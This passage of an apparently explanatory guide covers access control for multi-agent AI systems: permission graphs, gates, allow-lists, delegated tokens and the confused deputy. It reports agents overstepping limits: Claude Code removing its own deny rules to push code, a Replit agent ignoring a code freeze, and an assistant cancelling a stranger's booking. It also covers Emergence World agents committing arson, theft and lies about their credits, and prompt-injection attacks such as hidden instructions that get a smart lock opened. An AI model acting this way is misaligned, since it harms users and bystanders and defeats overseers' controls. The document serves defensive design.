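| Each command makes only one basic change | Yes | Too restrictive, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes |
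| No command creates agents or objects | Yes, but it can be very slow | Fix the set of agents and files, and check again after adding one |
| No command removes or destroys anything | No | Making permissions permanent doesn't make the system checkable |
| No command removes or destroys anything, and each checks at most one right | Yes | Simple sharing rules qualify, but a rule that checks for both a permission and an approval doesn't |

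The slowness of this check is a serious limitation. The booking company's matrix has 32 cells and four kinds of right, which allows 2¹²⁸ different matrices, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A checker would need to consider only those that the commands can produce. There may be few of these, but that isn't guaranteed. This case also excludes systems in which agents start their own helpers.

The easiest option for the company is to let only engineers change the matrix. The matrix then stays fixed between their changes, and the simple search is enough.

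### The take-grant model

Some companies do need agents that can share permissions and start helpers. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) studied a system, later known as the *take-grant model*, with rules simple enough to check quickly. They warned that even simple protection rules can "interact in extremely complex ways", so informal arguments about them often miss something.

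The model is a graph in which the points are subjects and objects and each arrow carries a set of rights. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, gives its four rules:

- *Take:* if *x* has the take right over *y*, it can copy any right that *y* has.
- *Grant:* if *x* has the grant right over *y*, it can give *y* any right that *x* has.
- *Create:* *x* can create a new point and give itself any rights over it.
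- *Remove:* *x* can give up rights that it has.

An algorithm can determine whether a given subject could ever get a given right. Its running time is proportional to the size of the starting graph, however many new points the subjects create. A company whose agents start helpers all day could therefore check its system once, provided permissions can move only through these four rules.

When two subjects cooperate, rights can move in either direction along an arrow between them, whether it is a take or a grant arrow. Suppose the planner has the take right over the coder, and the coder wants a right that the planner holds. The coder creates a new object. The planner takes the coder's grant right over this object and uses it to grant the wanted right to the object. The coder then takes that right from the object.

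Bishop calls a group of subjects an *island* if they are connected by take or grant arrows pointing in either direction. Any member can get any right that another member has. A modify right works much like a take right, since an agent that controls another can use whatever rights the other holds. In the booking example, the planner, coder and deployer would therefore form an island even without the loop. The deployer has no arrow to the planner, but it could get the planner's permissions if the planner chose to pass them on.

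It is realistic to assume that agents will cooperate, since even the agents in Anthropic's experiment, who began by locking each other out, mostly ended up making agreements. If a company lets its agents pass on permissions freely, it should treat every connected group as a single agent. If it forbids this, the arrows work in only one direction and the earlier calculation holds.

Bishop also separates the transfer of authority from the transfer of information. If the backup keeper can read the bookings database and write to a log that the planner reads, the planner can learn what is in the database without getting permission to read it. The effective-authority formula doesn't cover this transfer of information. Where secrecy matters, a designer should run a second search that traces which agents can read what others write.

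### Biba's integrity rules

A designer can prevent loops from forming instead of searching for them afterwards. The best-known method is Biba's integrity model, which the 1977 MITRE report set out for military computers. Every subject and object gets an integrity level, which expresses how much others can trust it. Under the report's *strict integrity* policy:

- A subject may read an object only if the object's level is at least as high as its own.
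- It may modify an object only if the object's level is no higher than its own.
- It may call on another subject only if that subject's level is no higher than its own.

Less trusted agents therefore cannot write anything that more trusted agents rely on. MITRE proves that information cannot move from a lower level to a higher one in any number of steps.

The booking company might rank the deployer highest, the coder in the middle and the planner lowest, because outsiders can send the planner text. The rules then forbid the arrows from the planner to the coder and from the coder to the deployer. They also rule out loops between levels, because every allowed arrow leads to the same level or a lower one. If the company gives the deletion right only to agents at the top level, no agent below that level can reach that right.

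But the company's work moves in the other direction. Customers' requests go to the planner, tasks go from the planner to the coder, and finished programs go from the coder to the deployer. Strict integrity would stop this work, because the coder couldn't read its tasks and the deployer couldn't read the programs it is supposed to install. MITRE recommended the strict policy but conceded that some users "may find its constraints too cumbersome for practical use."

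The report describes two looser policies. Under the *low-water-mark* policy, a subject may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. The coder could read a task from the planner but would then fall to the planner's level and lose its right to write to the repository. Only restarting the subject restores its level. Under the *ring* policy, a subject may read anything and keep its level, but it cannot modify anything above that level. This blocks direct tampering, but each subject must check what it reads for itself.

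Recent designs for agents reuse the low-water-mark idea and have the same drawback. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives any memory that an agent derives from other material the lowest authority among its inputs, and only the owner can raise it. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a model that reads untrusted data drops to the privilege of that data's source. The underlying difficulty, according to *Kairos* (2026), is that nobody can yet track which inputs influenced which part of a model's output. A cautious system has to assume that everything the agent has read may have influenced everything it writes, so one customer's message can lower the level of a whole day's work. *Trident* (2026) limits the problem by sealing untrusted values so that the planning model can pass them to a tool without seeing them.

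*Conflux* (2026) replaces the union with an intersection, so an action gets only the permissions held by everyone who influenced it. If a customer's message led the planner to request a deletion, the request would fail because customers may not delete agents. This protection depends on an accurate record of who influenced what. The test runs covered only actions that read data. Taken literally, the rule would also block the release of a bug fix that a customer had asked for, unless someone with the necessary authority could approve it.

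A working system therefore needs a few places where something can move to a higher level after a check. At the booking company, an engineer could review each change that the coder proposes to the deployer's settings. The coder would then no longer have an arrow to the deployer, because none of its changes would take effect without the engineer's approval. Reviewing takes the engineer's time, and the protection depends on how well the engineer does it. Integrity levels also don't protect against mistakes that the deployer makes on its own.

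### Influence and control

The worst-case calculation assumes that an agent will do anything wanted by someone with the right to modify it. Real agents sometimes ignore altered instructions or refuse to do harm, as the memory-file tests and Kanchi's simulations showed. If a planner tells the coder to get the backup keeper deleted, the coder might object.

This criticism has a long history in computer security. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that analyses based only on the arrangement of permissions have wrongly concluded that capability systems cannot enforce some basic policies, such as taking a permission back, because they ignore how the programs in between behave. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes "topological" bounds on authority from "behavioral" ones. The formula in this section gives a topological bound,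 since it depends only on where the arrows go. A behavioral bound could be much lower, but establishing it would require showing how each agent behaves.

For ordinary programs, an engineer can sometimes prove that from the code. For a language model, the engineer has only probabilities. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that correctly denies access 99% of the time, so an attacker gets through 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 99% refusal rate may be good enough against the planner's occasional mistakes, but not against an attacker who can keep sending the planner new messages.

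How much protection a refusal gives also depends on what the first agent can change.

| What the first agent can change | What could stop a harmful change from taking effect | How to count it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials | Nothing in the second agent | Always an arrow |
| Code and tools | Nothing in the second agent, since the computer simply runs them | Always an arrow |
| Settings | Nothing in the second agent, if ordinary software applies them | An arrow, unless the agent can change only harmless settings |
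| Instructions and memory | The second agent's model, which may ignore them | An arrow for any permission that could do serious damage |
| Messages | The second agent's model, which may also consider who sent them | Not an arrow, but worth a separate map |

Messages need their own map because they can have effects that no permission shows. Karp (2026), in an online discussion, gives the example of a service that updates a database on request. Anyone who may use the service has the authority to make that update, even without permission on the database itself. The coder has no permission to write to the live servers, but it has this kind of authority over them because the deployer's job is to install what the coder produces. Removing every modify right would not take that authority away.

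*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) keeps separate graphs for which agents can send messages, authorize actions and request them. Permission to send a message doesn't let an agent approve actions or use tools. Systems should work this way, but the separation fails if the receiving agent treats a message as an order. In an example from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a text message tells the agent that handles texts to have the agent that manages the phone's settings uninstall an application. The first agent passes on the request. If the second carried it out, it would be a *confused deputy*, a program that misuses its own permissions on someone else's behalf.

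Drawing an arrow for every message, though, would usually give the same result for careful and careless designs. In most multi-agent systems, every agent can message every other, directly or through a shared task list, so all the agents would end up in one loop with identical effective authority.

The worst case can also be too pessimistic because it includes engineers. They can usually change everything, so leaving them in the matrix makes every permission look as if it could leak. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing "reliable" subjects, which could pass on a right but can be trusted not to, before asking the safety question. For the booking company, these are its engineers and perhaps a small, well-tested program that checks changes. An agent shouldn't count as reliable merely because it has behaved well so far, since its behaviour can change with the next message it reads or the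 next version of its model.

A modify right can also be too narrow to give one agent useful control over another. If the coder can change only how much detail the deployer writes to its log, the designer can leave out the arrow for that right, provided something outside the coder enforces the limit.

In the booking example, the coder's arrow is more dangerous than the planner's because it covers settings, while the planner's covers only instructions. If the company has time to remove only one arrow this week, it should remove the coder's.

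## Deciding which restrictions to write down and which to enforce

Once the booking company knows which powers to limit, it has to decide how to limit each one. It can give the agent a *written rule* that states the restriction, put a runtime gate in front of the action, or leave out the tool so that the agent cannot request the action.

An agent can break a written rule, as a coding agent at Replit did when it ignored a code freeze. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such rules "Pretty Please" policies and advises against relying on them wherever a hard mechanism could enforce the same restriction. Many restrictions can't be enforced that way, though. For example, no program can reliably tell whether the coder changed more of the booking software than a task needed, because the answer depends on the task's purpose.

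The choice therefore depends on whether the agent ever has a good reason to take the action and, if it does, whether a program can recognise that reason from records it can look up. Some of the company's answers might be:

| Restriction | How to impose it | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The coder stays off the live servers | No tool or password for them | It never needs them |
| The deployer installs only tested, approved releases | Gate | A program can look up the test result and the approval |
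| The backup keeper deletes only expired copies | Gate | Each copy has an expiry date on record |
| The planner doesn't promise refunds | Written rule, with spot checks by a person | A program can't reliably recognise a promise |
| The coder changes only what its task requires | Written rule, with review before release | "Requires" depends on the purpose of the task |

Leaving out a tool is the most reliable choice, since there are no conditions to get wrong. But it works only if none of the agent's other tools, such as a command line, can do the same thing.

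### How a gate handles a request

Suppose the deployer wants to install release 212 on the third live server.

1. The deployer's model outputs a request that names the tool, the release and the server. So far nothing has happened to the server.
2. The gate, a separate program, receives the request. It identifies the sender from the credential on the connection and ignores any name in the text.
3. It checks the target: may this agent install anything on this server?
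4. It checks the conditions by looking up the test results and the engineer's approval for this exact version of the release.
5. If everything holds, the gate performs the installation, using a password that the deployer doesn't have. Otherwise it returns a refusal with a reason, and the deployer can try something else.
6. The gate logs the request, the decision and what actually happened on the server.

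Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write a gate of this kind as a function:

*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The function contains no language model, changes nothing itself, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. The tests involved a single agent. With several agents, the gate also needs the sender's identity as an input.

The facts in step 4 have to come from records. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that uses only real tool results and the user's messages, never the model's own claims. The user's messages are risky evidence when the users are strangers. In one of Reddy and colleagues' test cases, a customer gives an airline's agent false information to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The agent handled the case correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the gate, which checked the booking record, and in at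 most 1 of 16 without it.

Reddy and colleagues tested four gates on 50 airline tasks in which the tools would carry out any well-formed request, even one that broke the written policy. Without gates, 78% of the failures they observed left the database wrong and produced no error message. The gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody repeated that test. These safety checks made the agents more useful because an agent that had not yet made a wrong change could still make the right one.

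In a retail test, the tools already rejected forbidden requests, and adding gates did not improve results. A company that writes its own tools may find it simplest to put checks inside them.

Some designs use a second language model as the gate, which can apply rules that need interpretation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) lists several such systems alongside rule-based ones. The extra model adds delay. In *NOMOS*, simulations with a reimplementation of one such system, PolicyGuard, took 74% longer on average, while a rule-based gate answered in microseconds. A model acting as a gate can also make mistakes and be misled by planted text, so it suits restrictions that would otherwise only be written down and shouldn't replace a rule-based check that a programmer could write.

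The designer must also decide what happens if the gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the action go ahead, so that bugs in the gates wouldn't block legitimate work. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a crash in a gate that protects a deletion tool should block the deletion, because otherwise anyone who can crash the gate can get past it.

### Where to keep the gate and its policy

A gate doesn't protect anything if the agent can edit the gate's policy. *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges* (Bosch, 2026) describes an ordinary case. Bosch had told Claude Code to block itself from publishing code with "git push", and the agent had added deny rules to its own settings file. Later, Bosch wanted to publish two changes, but the rules kept blocking them. Bosch asked how to change the settings, "or just do the bash to give you full permission right now." The agent deleted the two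 deny rules, published both changes and then offered to put the rules back.

This is one user's account, and as Bosch notes, the message can be read as an order, so the agent may have been obeying it. Either way, the restriction lasted only until the agent interpreted a sentence as permission to remove it. If Bosch alone had been able to edit the file, the agent would have had to explain how to change the setting and leave the decision to Bosch.

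The booking company takes several precautions to keep the gate out of the agents' reach. The gate runs on its own machine, under an account that no agent can use. Only engineers can write to the repository that holds its policy. No agent can stop its process, update its software or edit its log. Only the gate holds the passwords for the actions it protects, because an agent with its own password for the live servers could bypass it.

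The gate also needs its own column in the inventory and the access matrix. An agent that can edit the policy has an arrow to the gate, so it can effectively do everything the gate can do. That arrow would be the most dangerous one in the matrix because the gate holds the company's most dangerous passwords.

### Emergence World

Emergence World, a simulated town created by the company Emergence AI, shows how differently agents can treat the same written rules. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026, *Emergence World*) ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

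Each agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and three kinds of memory. It had more than 120 tools for moving around, talking, voting, publishing and trading. Agents earned credits, spent them on energy, and died if their energy ran out.

The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson. According to the paper, the agents received these rules as text in a town constitution, in notes in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives at every turn), and in the tool descriptions. The tools for punching, stealing and setting fires still worked. The researchers included them to create moral dilemmas and observe what the agents would do.

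The violation totals below come from Emergence AI's own post, also called *Emergence World*, and the other figures from the paper.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Violations | Verified deceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok | 0, all dead within about 4 days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 | 0 |

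The agents in GPT-5-mini's world broke almost no rules, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive, so a low violation count isn't enough.

The paper counts 237 violations in the mixed world instead of 352, and neither source explains the difference. Flora and Mira, two agents running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237, or 91%. The two agents running on Claude accounted for three, all committed by Kade, the town's risk researcher. After Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade had broken no rules in the all-Claude town.

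Agents running on Grok changed in the other direction. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues call such changes *normative drift*, meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, so the drop could be partly chance. But a company that tests a written rule on one agent alone shouldn't assume that the agent will follow it as well among others.

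The paper contrasts prompt rules with gates. A prompt rule is "a soft constraint enforced by the model's training", and it can fail under long pressure or manipulation. A gate blocks the action "regardless of what the agent reasons or asserts." The town's software already had simple gates that blocked agents from voting anywhere but the town hall or filing a complaint anywhere but the police station. It had no gate against arson, so an agent could set fire to the library.

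### Removing and adding agents by vote

The town's laws also let any agent propose removing another, and the proposal passed if 70% of the agents voted for it. The Town Hall Administrator, a separate agent that was also a language model, then carried out the decision. It never acted on its own initiative, but it could create agents, remove them and amend the constitution.

In the best-known case, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Emergence AI, which presents the case as a milestone, says that the vote followed a breakdown in the town's governance and in Mira's relationships, and that Mira called it "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence" in its diary. The town counted this vote like any other and had no step to check whether the agent facing removal had been manipulated into casting it.

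Creating agents failed in a different way. The mixed town's survivors approved a proposal for a new agent called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival and wrote a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared in the list of residents. The researchers' audit later counted an agent's claim about Lux as misinformation because no such agent existed.

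This is why the last step in the gate's procedure logs what actually happened. If the booking company's deployer reports that it has retired an old agent, the gate should confirm that the process has ended and the account no longer works. Wrongly recording a deletion would be worse than the mistake about Lux, because an agent everyone believes is gone could keep running with all its permissions.

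### How much weight the study can bear

The written rules were weak. The constitution's five original articles, which the paper reprints, don't mention theft, violence or arson. The system prompt calls violence criminal and stealing illegal and "not recommended", but doesn't mention arson. The only warning against arson is in the arson tool's description, which calls it an extreme criminal act and then tells the agent to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos." An agent could easily read that as guidance on how to play its character.

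The prompts also encouraged conflict. Agents had an "Influence" score, and one way to restore it was to "assert social dominance through physical interactions". Punching was the first example listed. The conflict mediator, Anchor, had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. Flora's role was to use resources to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals".

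Prompts alone can't explain the differences between the towns, because all five used the same prompts and the Claude agents committed no violations. In the mixed town, Anchor committed three violations and Flora committed 114.

The figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that the general pattern held while the numbers varied. Some numbers in the paper also conflict, such as Flora's arson count, which is 28 in one place and 56 in another. The models were the vendors' cheaper versions and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the totals are weak evidence of what current models would do. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject because, as Verdict reported, it builds agent systems for companies.

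The Claude town is the best evidence in the study that written rules can work. Ten agents went 15 days without a theft, a punch or a fire, although the rules were vague and the tools were always available. But the town also had more verified deception than any other in the study. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits and was about to shut down when the town's ledger showed it had credits left.

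That comparison also needs some caution. The researchers counted a false claim sent to five agents as five deceptions, and all 29 of the Claude town's flagged messages came from about six episodes. The count of 18 excludes the other 11, which belonged to experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react. The false claims about credits were unusually easy to check. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the rules prohibited deception. It lists deception among the prohibited acts but defines this category of misconduct as breaking no explicit rule.

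No gate in the town could have checked whether a message was honest. But requiring agents to request credits through a form could have prevented this particular lie, because the software could have filled in the sender's balance from the ledger.

### The same town with a gate

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested a town in which a gate blocked the crimes, which Akkil and colleagues hadn't done. They couldn't get the original software, so they built a smaller version from the published prompts and logs. It had 39 tools and ten agents running on a newer Grok model, and each run lasted two or three simulated days.

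In eight runs, a gate blocked every attempted punch, threat, theft and arson, and the towns had no crimes. In five comparison runs without a gate, agents committed 191 crimes. Agents in the gated runs still made 124 attempts, although their prompts mentioned the gate, and Anchor made 109 of those attempts.

The gate blocked the actions it covered, but one of the eight gated towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. Agents also wasted turns attempting the blocked actions. These agents never had a legitimate reason to punch anyone, so removing the four tools would have been simpler.

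Two alternatives to a gate worked badly. In one set of runs, the software digitally signed and logged every action but blocked none, and crime stayed at about the same level. A log helps only if someone or something acts on it. In another set, agents could report crimes and the software punished the offender. Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes in those runs and received 54 of the 57 punishments. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

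The researchers also divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the gate. While that organisation was honest, the agents committed no crimes. When it exempted its own agents, one of them, Anchor, committed 71. Crime stopped again when every organisation used a system called CoordX to check every action for itself. The booking company owns all its agents, so it doesn't face this exact problem, but an agent with administrator rights on the gate's machine would be in the same position as the dishonest organisation.

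Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed CoordX, so they have a stake in these results. They registered their plans in advance and published all their runs. The main weaknesses are the small number of runs, the use of one model, and the dependence on Anchor, whose instructions called for conflict. The agents couldn't attack the gate, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would resist an attack.

### What gates cannot do

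A gate can't determine why an agent made a request. When the deployer takes down a release, it may be responding to a fault or to planted text in an error report, and the request looks the same in both cases. The gate can block some bad requests by checking whether the server really is reporting errors, but a request that passes this check may still have been prompted by planted text. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the request and the current records, and exclude policies that need legal interpretation or human judgment.

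A gate that checks each request separately also misses harmful combinations of permitted actions. The deployer is allowed to delete old releases and install new ones. If it deletes every old release and then installs a faulty one, the company has no earlier release to restore.

More elaborate gates can catch some of these combinations. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes one design that compares each request with the current state of the system, and another that checks the whole sequence of actions so far and blocks any action that would break a rule. Either could stop the deployer from deleting the last working release, but someone has to think of the combination first. An agent with 20 tools has 400 possible sequences of two calls and 8,000 of three, not counting the different targets each call could have.

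A gate can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant discovered that the booking system didn't stop customers from cancelling each other's reservations, and it cancelled a stranger's. The system's builders had presumably never considered that a customer might try this.

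### Allow-lists and deny-lists

An agent with a *deny-list* may take any action that isn't on the list, while an agent with an *allow-list* may take only the actions on it. Allow-lists follow the principle of fail-safe defaults, and they are better for agents because an agent that is blocked from finishing a task one way looks for another.

In some of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' runs, the gate allowed a limited number of each crime. In one, the agents used up their quota of threats and moved on to punching. A deny-list that blocked only the most common harmful action would have had the same result. The problem is much worse on a command line, where an agent can delete a file with the usual command, with a short program or by overwriting the contents.

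An allow-list is only as narrow as its broadest entry. If the coder's list includes "run any Python program", it allows almost everything Python can do. For the booking company, "restart server 3" is a useful entry, but "run commands on server 3" is too broad to be useful.

Allow-lists cause more false refusals, since nobody can predict everything an agent will legitimately need. Small error rates add up over a long task. If a gate wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests, and the errors are independent, a task with 50 requests has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finishing without a false refusal. The agent can often find another way, but in one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent repeatedly ran into a refusal and failed all five attempts.

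A gate can be wrong in most of its refusals. One of Reddy and colleagues' gates checked changes to baggage, and 40 of its 42 refusals blocked a change that was part of the correct solution. Their gate for cancellations made no errors in 161 refusals. Both gates followed fixed rules, so a gate can be predictable and still be wrong. Before a company lets a new gate block anything, it should run the gate for a while only recording what it would have refused, and have someone read the record.

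False refusals also lead people to weaken the restrictions, and if a gate refuses too much, people may switch it off. Bosch's deny rules were working as written, but Bosch had expected a prompt asking for approval. After getting a flat refusal instead, Bosch asked for "full permission".

The usual compromise is to ask a person to approve doubtful actions, but people can approve only so many. If the company's four agents each make 100 requests an hour and an engineer spends ten seconds on each request, reviewing an hour's requests takes 67 minutes. The engineer will fall behind or, more likely, start approving requests without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Akkil and colleagues likewise argue that human review of every action doesn't scale, because it uses up the time the agents were supposed to save.

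The company should therefore ask for approval rarely, and only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting the bookings database but not restarting a server. The request should show the engineer facts the gate has looked up, such as how many bookings the database holds and when someone last tested the backup. The deploying agent's explanation is less useful, because it may repeat whatever misled the agent.

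## Giving each agent its own identity, role and limited delegated authority

If the coder and the deployer log in with the same password, a gate can't distinguish them and has to give both the same permissions. The booking company has to give each agent its own identity and credentials before it can rely on its gates.

### Setting up identities, accounts and roles

The company starts by giving each agent its own identity, a name in the company's login system that no other agent or person uses. Each running copy of an agent also needs its own. Microsoft advises keeping an agent's identity stable rather than creating a new one for every task. Separate identities help most when someone has to find out what went wrong. According to an article on delegation from the publisher O'Reilly, when three agents share a service account (a login for software), "every action looks the same in your logs."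 Separate identities also add administrative work, because someone has to review each one and remove it when its agent is retired.

Separate names achieve little if the agents share a key, so the next step is to give each agent its own. If the coder's key leaks into a public test log and the deployer uses the same one, the company must either leave the leaked key active or halt its deployments. With separate keys, it can cancel only the coder's. But it then has more keys to store and replace, and it has to check that no agent can read where the keys are stored.

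Third, each agent gets its own account and, where possible, its own machine. Separate accounts prevent an ordinary agent from stopping another's process or reading its private files, but they don't restrain an agent with administrator rights. Separate machines do, unless the agent is an administrator on both. They also prevent the kind of accidental sharing that started the fight among Anthropic's maths agents. However, extra machines cost money, and agents that used to exchange files through a shared folder need another channel, which needs its own permissions.

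The fourth step is to replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones that cover a single task. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed token for each approved action. In its sample banking policy, the token for sending money expires after 30 seconds and works once, so a thief has little time to use it. A system can also tie each token to the agent that received it, and one that did so in *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) rejected stolen tokens unless the attacker could also present the victim's identity. An administrator on a shared machine might be able to copy both the token and the identity, which is another reason to use separate machines.

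Short-lived credentials can expire in the middle of a long job, so agents need a way to renew them. Every agent also depends on the service that issues the credentials. That service belongs in the inventory, since anyone who can stop it can stop all the agents.

Finally, the company separates the roles of building, approving, deploying and deleting. The coder builds a release, an engineer approves it, and the deployer installs it. For now, an engineer takes over the deployer's right to delete agents. A coder misled by planted text can still write a bad release, but it can't approve or install it.

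Separation causes delays, and it can make a legitimate job impossible. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao automatically checked a customer-service policy with eight permissions and found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer. One rule required the agent to hold certain other permissions first, and another rule prohibited that combination. This kind of mistake is easy to make and hard to spot by reading the rules one at a time.

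### Passing permissions to a helper

Agents often start helper agents for parts of a job. Dantuluri and Sundi studied three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, by running one and reading the code of the other two. They report that none has a built-in limit on what a helper can do, so this is left to the developer.

A sensible limit is that a helper receives only the permissions that its parent holds and its task needs. If *G* is the set of permissions the parent holds and *N* is the set the task needs, the helper gets the overlap, *G* ∩ *N*. Suppose the coder holds these six permissions:

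1. Read its assigned tasks
2. Read the repository
3. Write to the repository
4. Delete files in the repository
5. Run tests on the test server
6. Change the test server's settings

It starts a repair helper to fix the double-booking. The repair helper starts a test runner, which starts a summariser to explain any failures.

| Helper | Parent holds | Task needs | Helper receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
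| Repair helper | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Test runner | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 5, 6 | 2, 5 |
| Summariser | 2, 5 | 2 | 2 |

The test runner needs permission 6 because one test sets the server's clock to New Year's Eve. The repair helper can't pass on that permission because it doesn't hold it. The test runner has to report that it can't run the test, and the coder can then decide whether to grant the permission directly. This takes some time, but no helper in the chain can ever hold more permissions than the agent above it.

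Suppose each agent copies the coder's key to the next because that is the quickest way to get everything working. All three helpers then hold permissions 1 to 6, whatever their instructions say, because the repository and the test server check only the key. The summariser, which reads test output that may contain planted text, can delete the repository's files. Even if only the repair helper passes on its own key, the test runner gains permission 3 and can edit the program it is supposed to test.

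Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked helper with the full credential could perform all 8,100, while one with a narrowed token could perform 1.5 on average. The result follows almost directly from the design, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind. The comparison is still useful because every system the company adds increases what a hijacked helper can do with the full credential, whereas a narrowed token ties the helper's access to its task.

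A helper may also keep working after its task is cancelled, for example if it was waiting in a queue when an engineer cancelled the job. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by cancelling every permission derived from the one that someone withdraws. In five tests, a worker tried to send data after its task was cancelled. DelegateGuard blocked all five attempts, whereas a plain list of allowed destinations let them all through.

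The overlap rule depends on an accurate list of what the task needs. With correct lists, DelegateGuard stopped all 45 attacks in one test set. After the researchers added a single external destination "for convenience", 30 of the 45 succeeded, even though the software enforced its policy correctly. Frontier models drew up such lists badly in Tu and Tu's tests, so a person should check any list that includes a dangerous permission.

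Narrowing also can't prevent misuse of a permission that the task needs. In tests with a small language model, DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9. All nine leaks came from a code-review task in which the helper had to post comments that outsiders could read, so it could include the secret in one. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any check that ignores what a message contains will allow such leaks. A check on content stopped the leaks in their tests but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

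### The confused deputy

The overlap rule works for helpers that start with no permissions, but not for the planner and the coder. The planner can't write to the repository, so a coder limited to the planner's permissions couldn't do its job. Each agent has to keep its own permissions, and the planner can only ask the coder to use them.

Giving agents separate roles limits how many of them need powerful permissions. In an example from O'Reilly, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to carry it out. Only the banking agent needs access to the bank. But because it acts on requests from agents with fewer permissions, it could become a confused deputy, which means someone who lacks its permissions could get it to misuse them on their behalf.

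The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. According to EPFL's summary, the compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user named that file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

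The access check worked correctly, because the compiler had permission to write to the billing file. UT Austin's *25 Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the user's authority to write to the user's files and the administrator's authority to write to system files, and it used the administrator's when it should have used the user's. A capability avoids this mistake by requiring the user to pass the compiler an open file instead of a file name, so the user can pass only files they are able to open.

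An agent that accepts requests from other agents is more exposed than the compiler was, because any sentence can mislead it, not just a file name. A request may also not show where it originated. When the planner asks the backup keeper to restore Tuesday's bookings, the backup keeper can't tell from the request whether the idea came from an engineer or from a customer's message.

The backup keeper's gate should therefore check who is asking as well as what the backup keeper may do. The company could let the planner request a trial restore on a spare machine, but require an engineer's name on any restore over live data. Within one company, the login system can confirm these identities. Confirming them between companies is harder. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among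 the missing infrastructure.

### SEAGENT

In January 2026, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* presented SEAGENT, which tries to recover a request's history by recording how information moves. It is a *mandatory access control* system, meaning that central rules decide what each agent may do and the agents can't change them. It works in four steps:

1. Before any work starts, the operator labels every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels record what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how much harm it could do, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal. An agent is either trusted or unverified.
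2. During a task, SEAGENT draws a graph. It adds an arrow when an agent calls a tool or messages another agent, and when a tool or database returns information.
3. When an agent calls a tool, SEAGENT searches the graph for forbidden paths that end at that tool.
4. If it finds one, it blocks the call or asks the user, depending on the rule. If no rule matches, it allows the call.

In the paper's main example, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside source. The search agent has hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent can't access the lock itself, but the lock agent complies with the request. SEAGENT detects a path from an unverified agent through a trusted one to a dangerous tool and blocks the final call.

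The researchers tested SEAGENT on two public sets of prompt-injection attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. No attack succeeded with SEAGENT in place, whereas without protection, attacks succeeded in 7% to 80% of InjecAgent cases, depending on the type of attack, and in 39% of AgentDojo cases.

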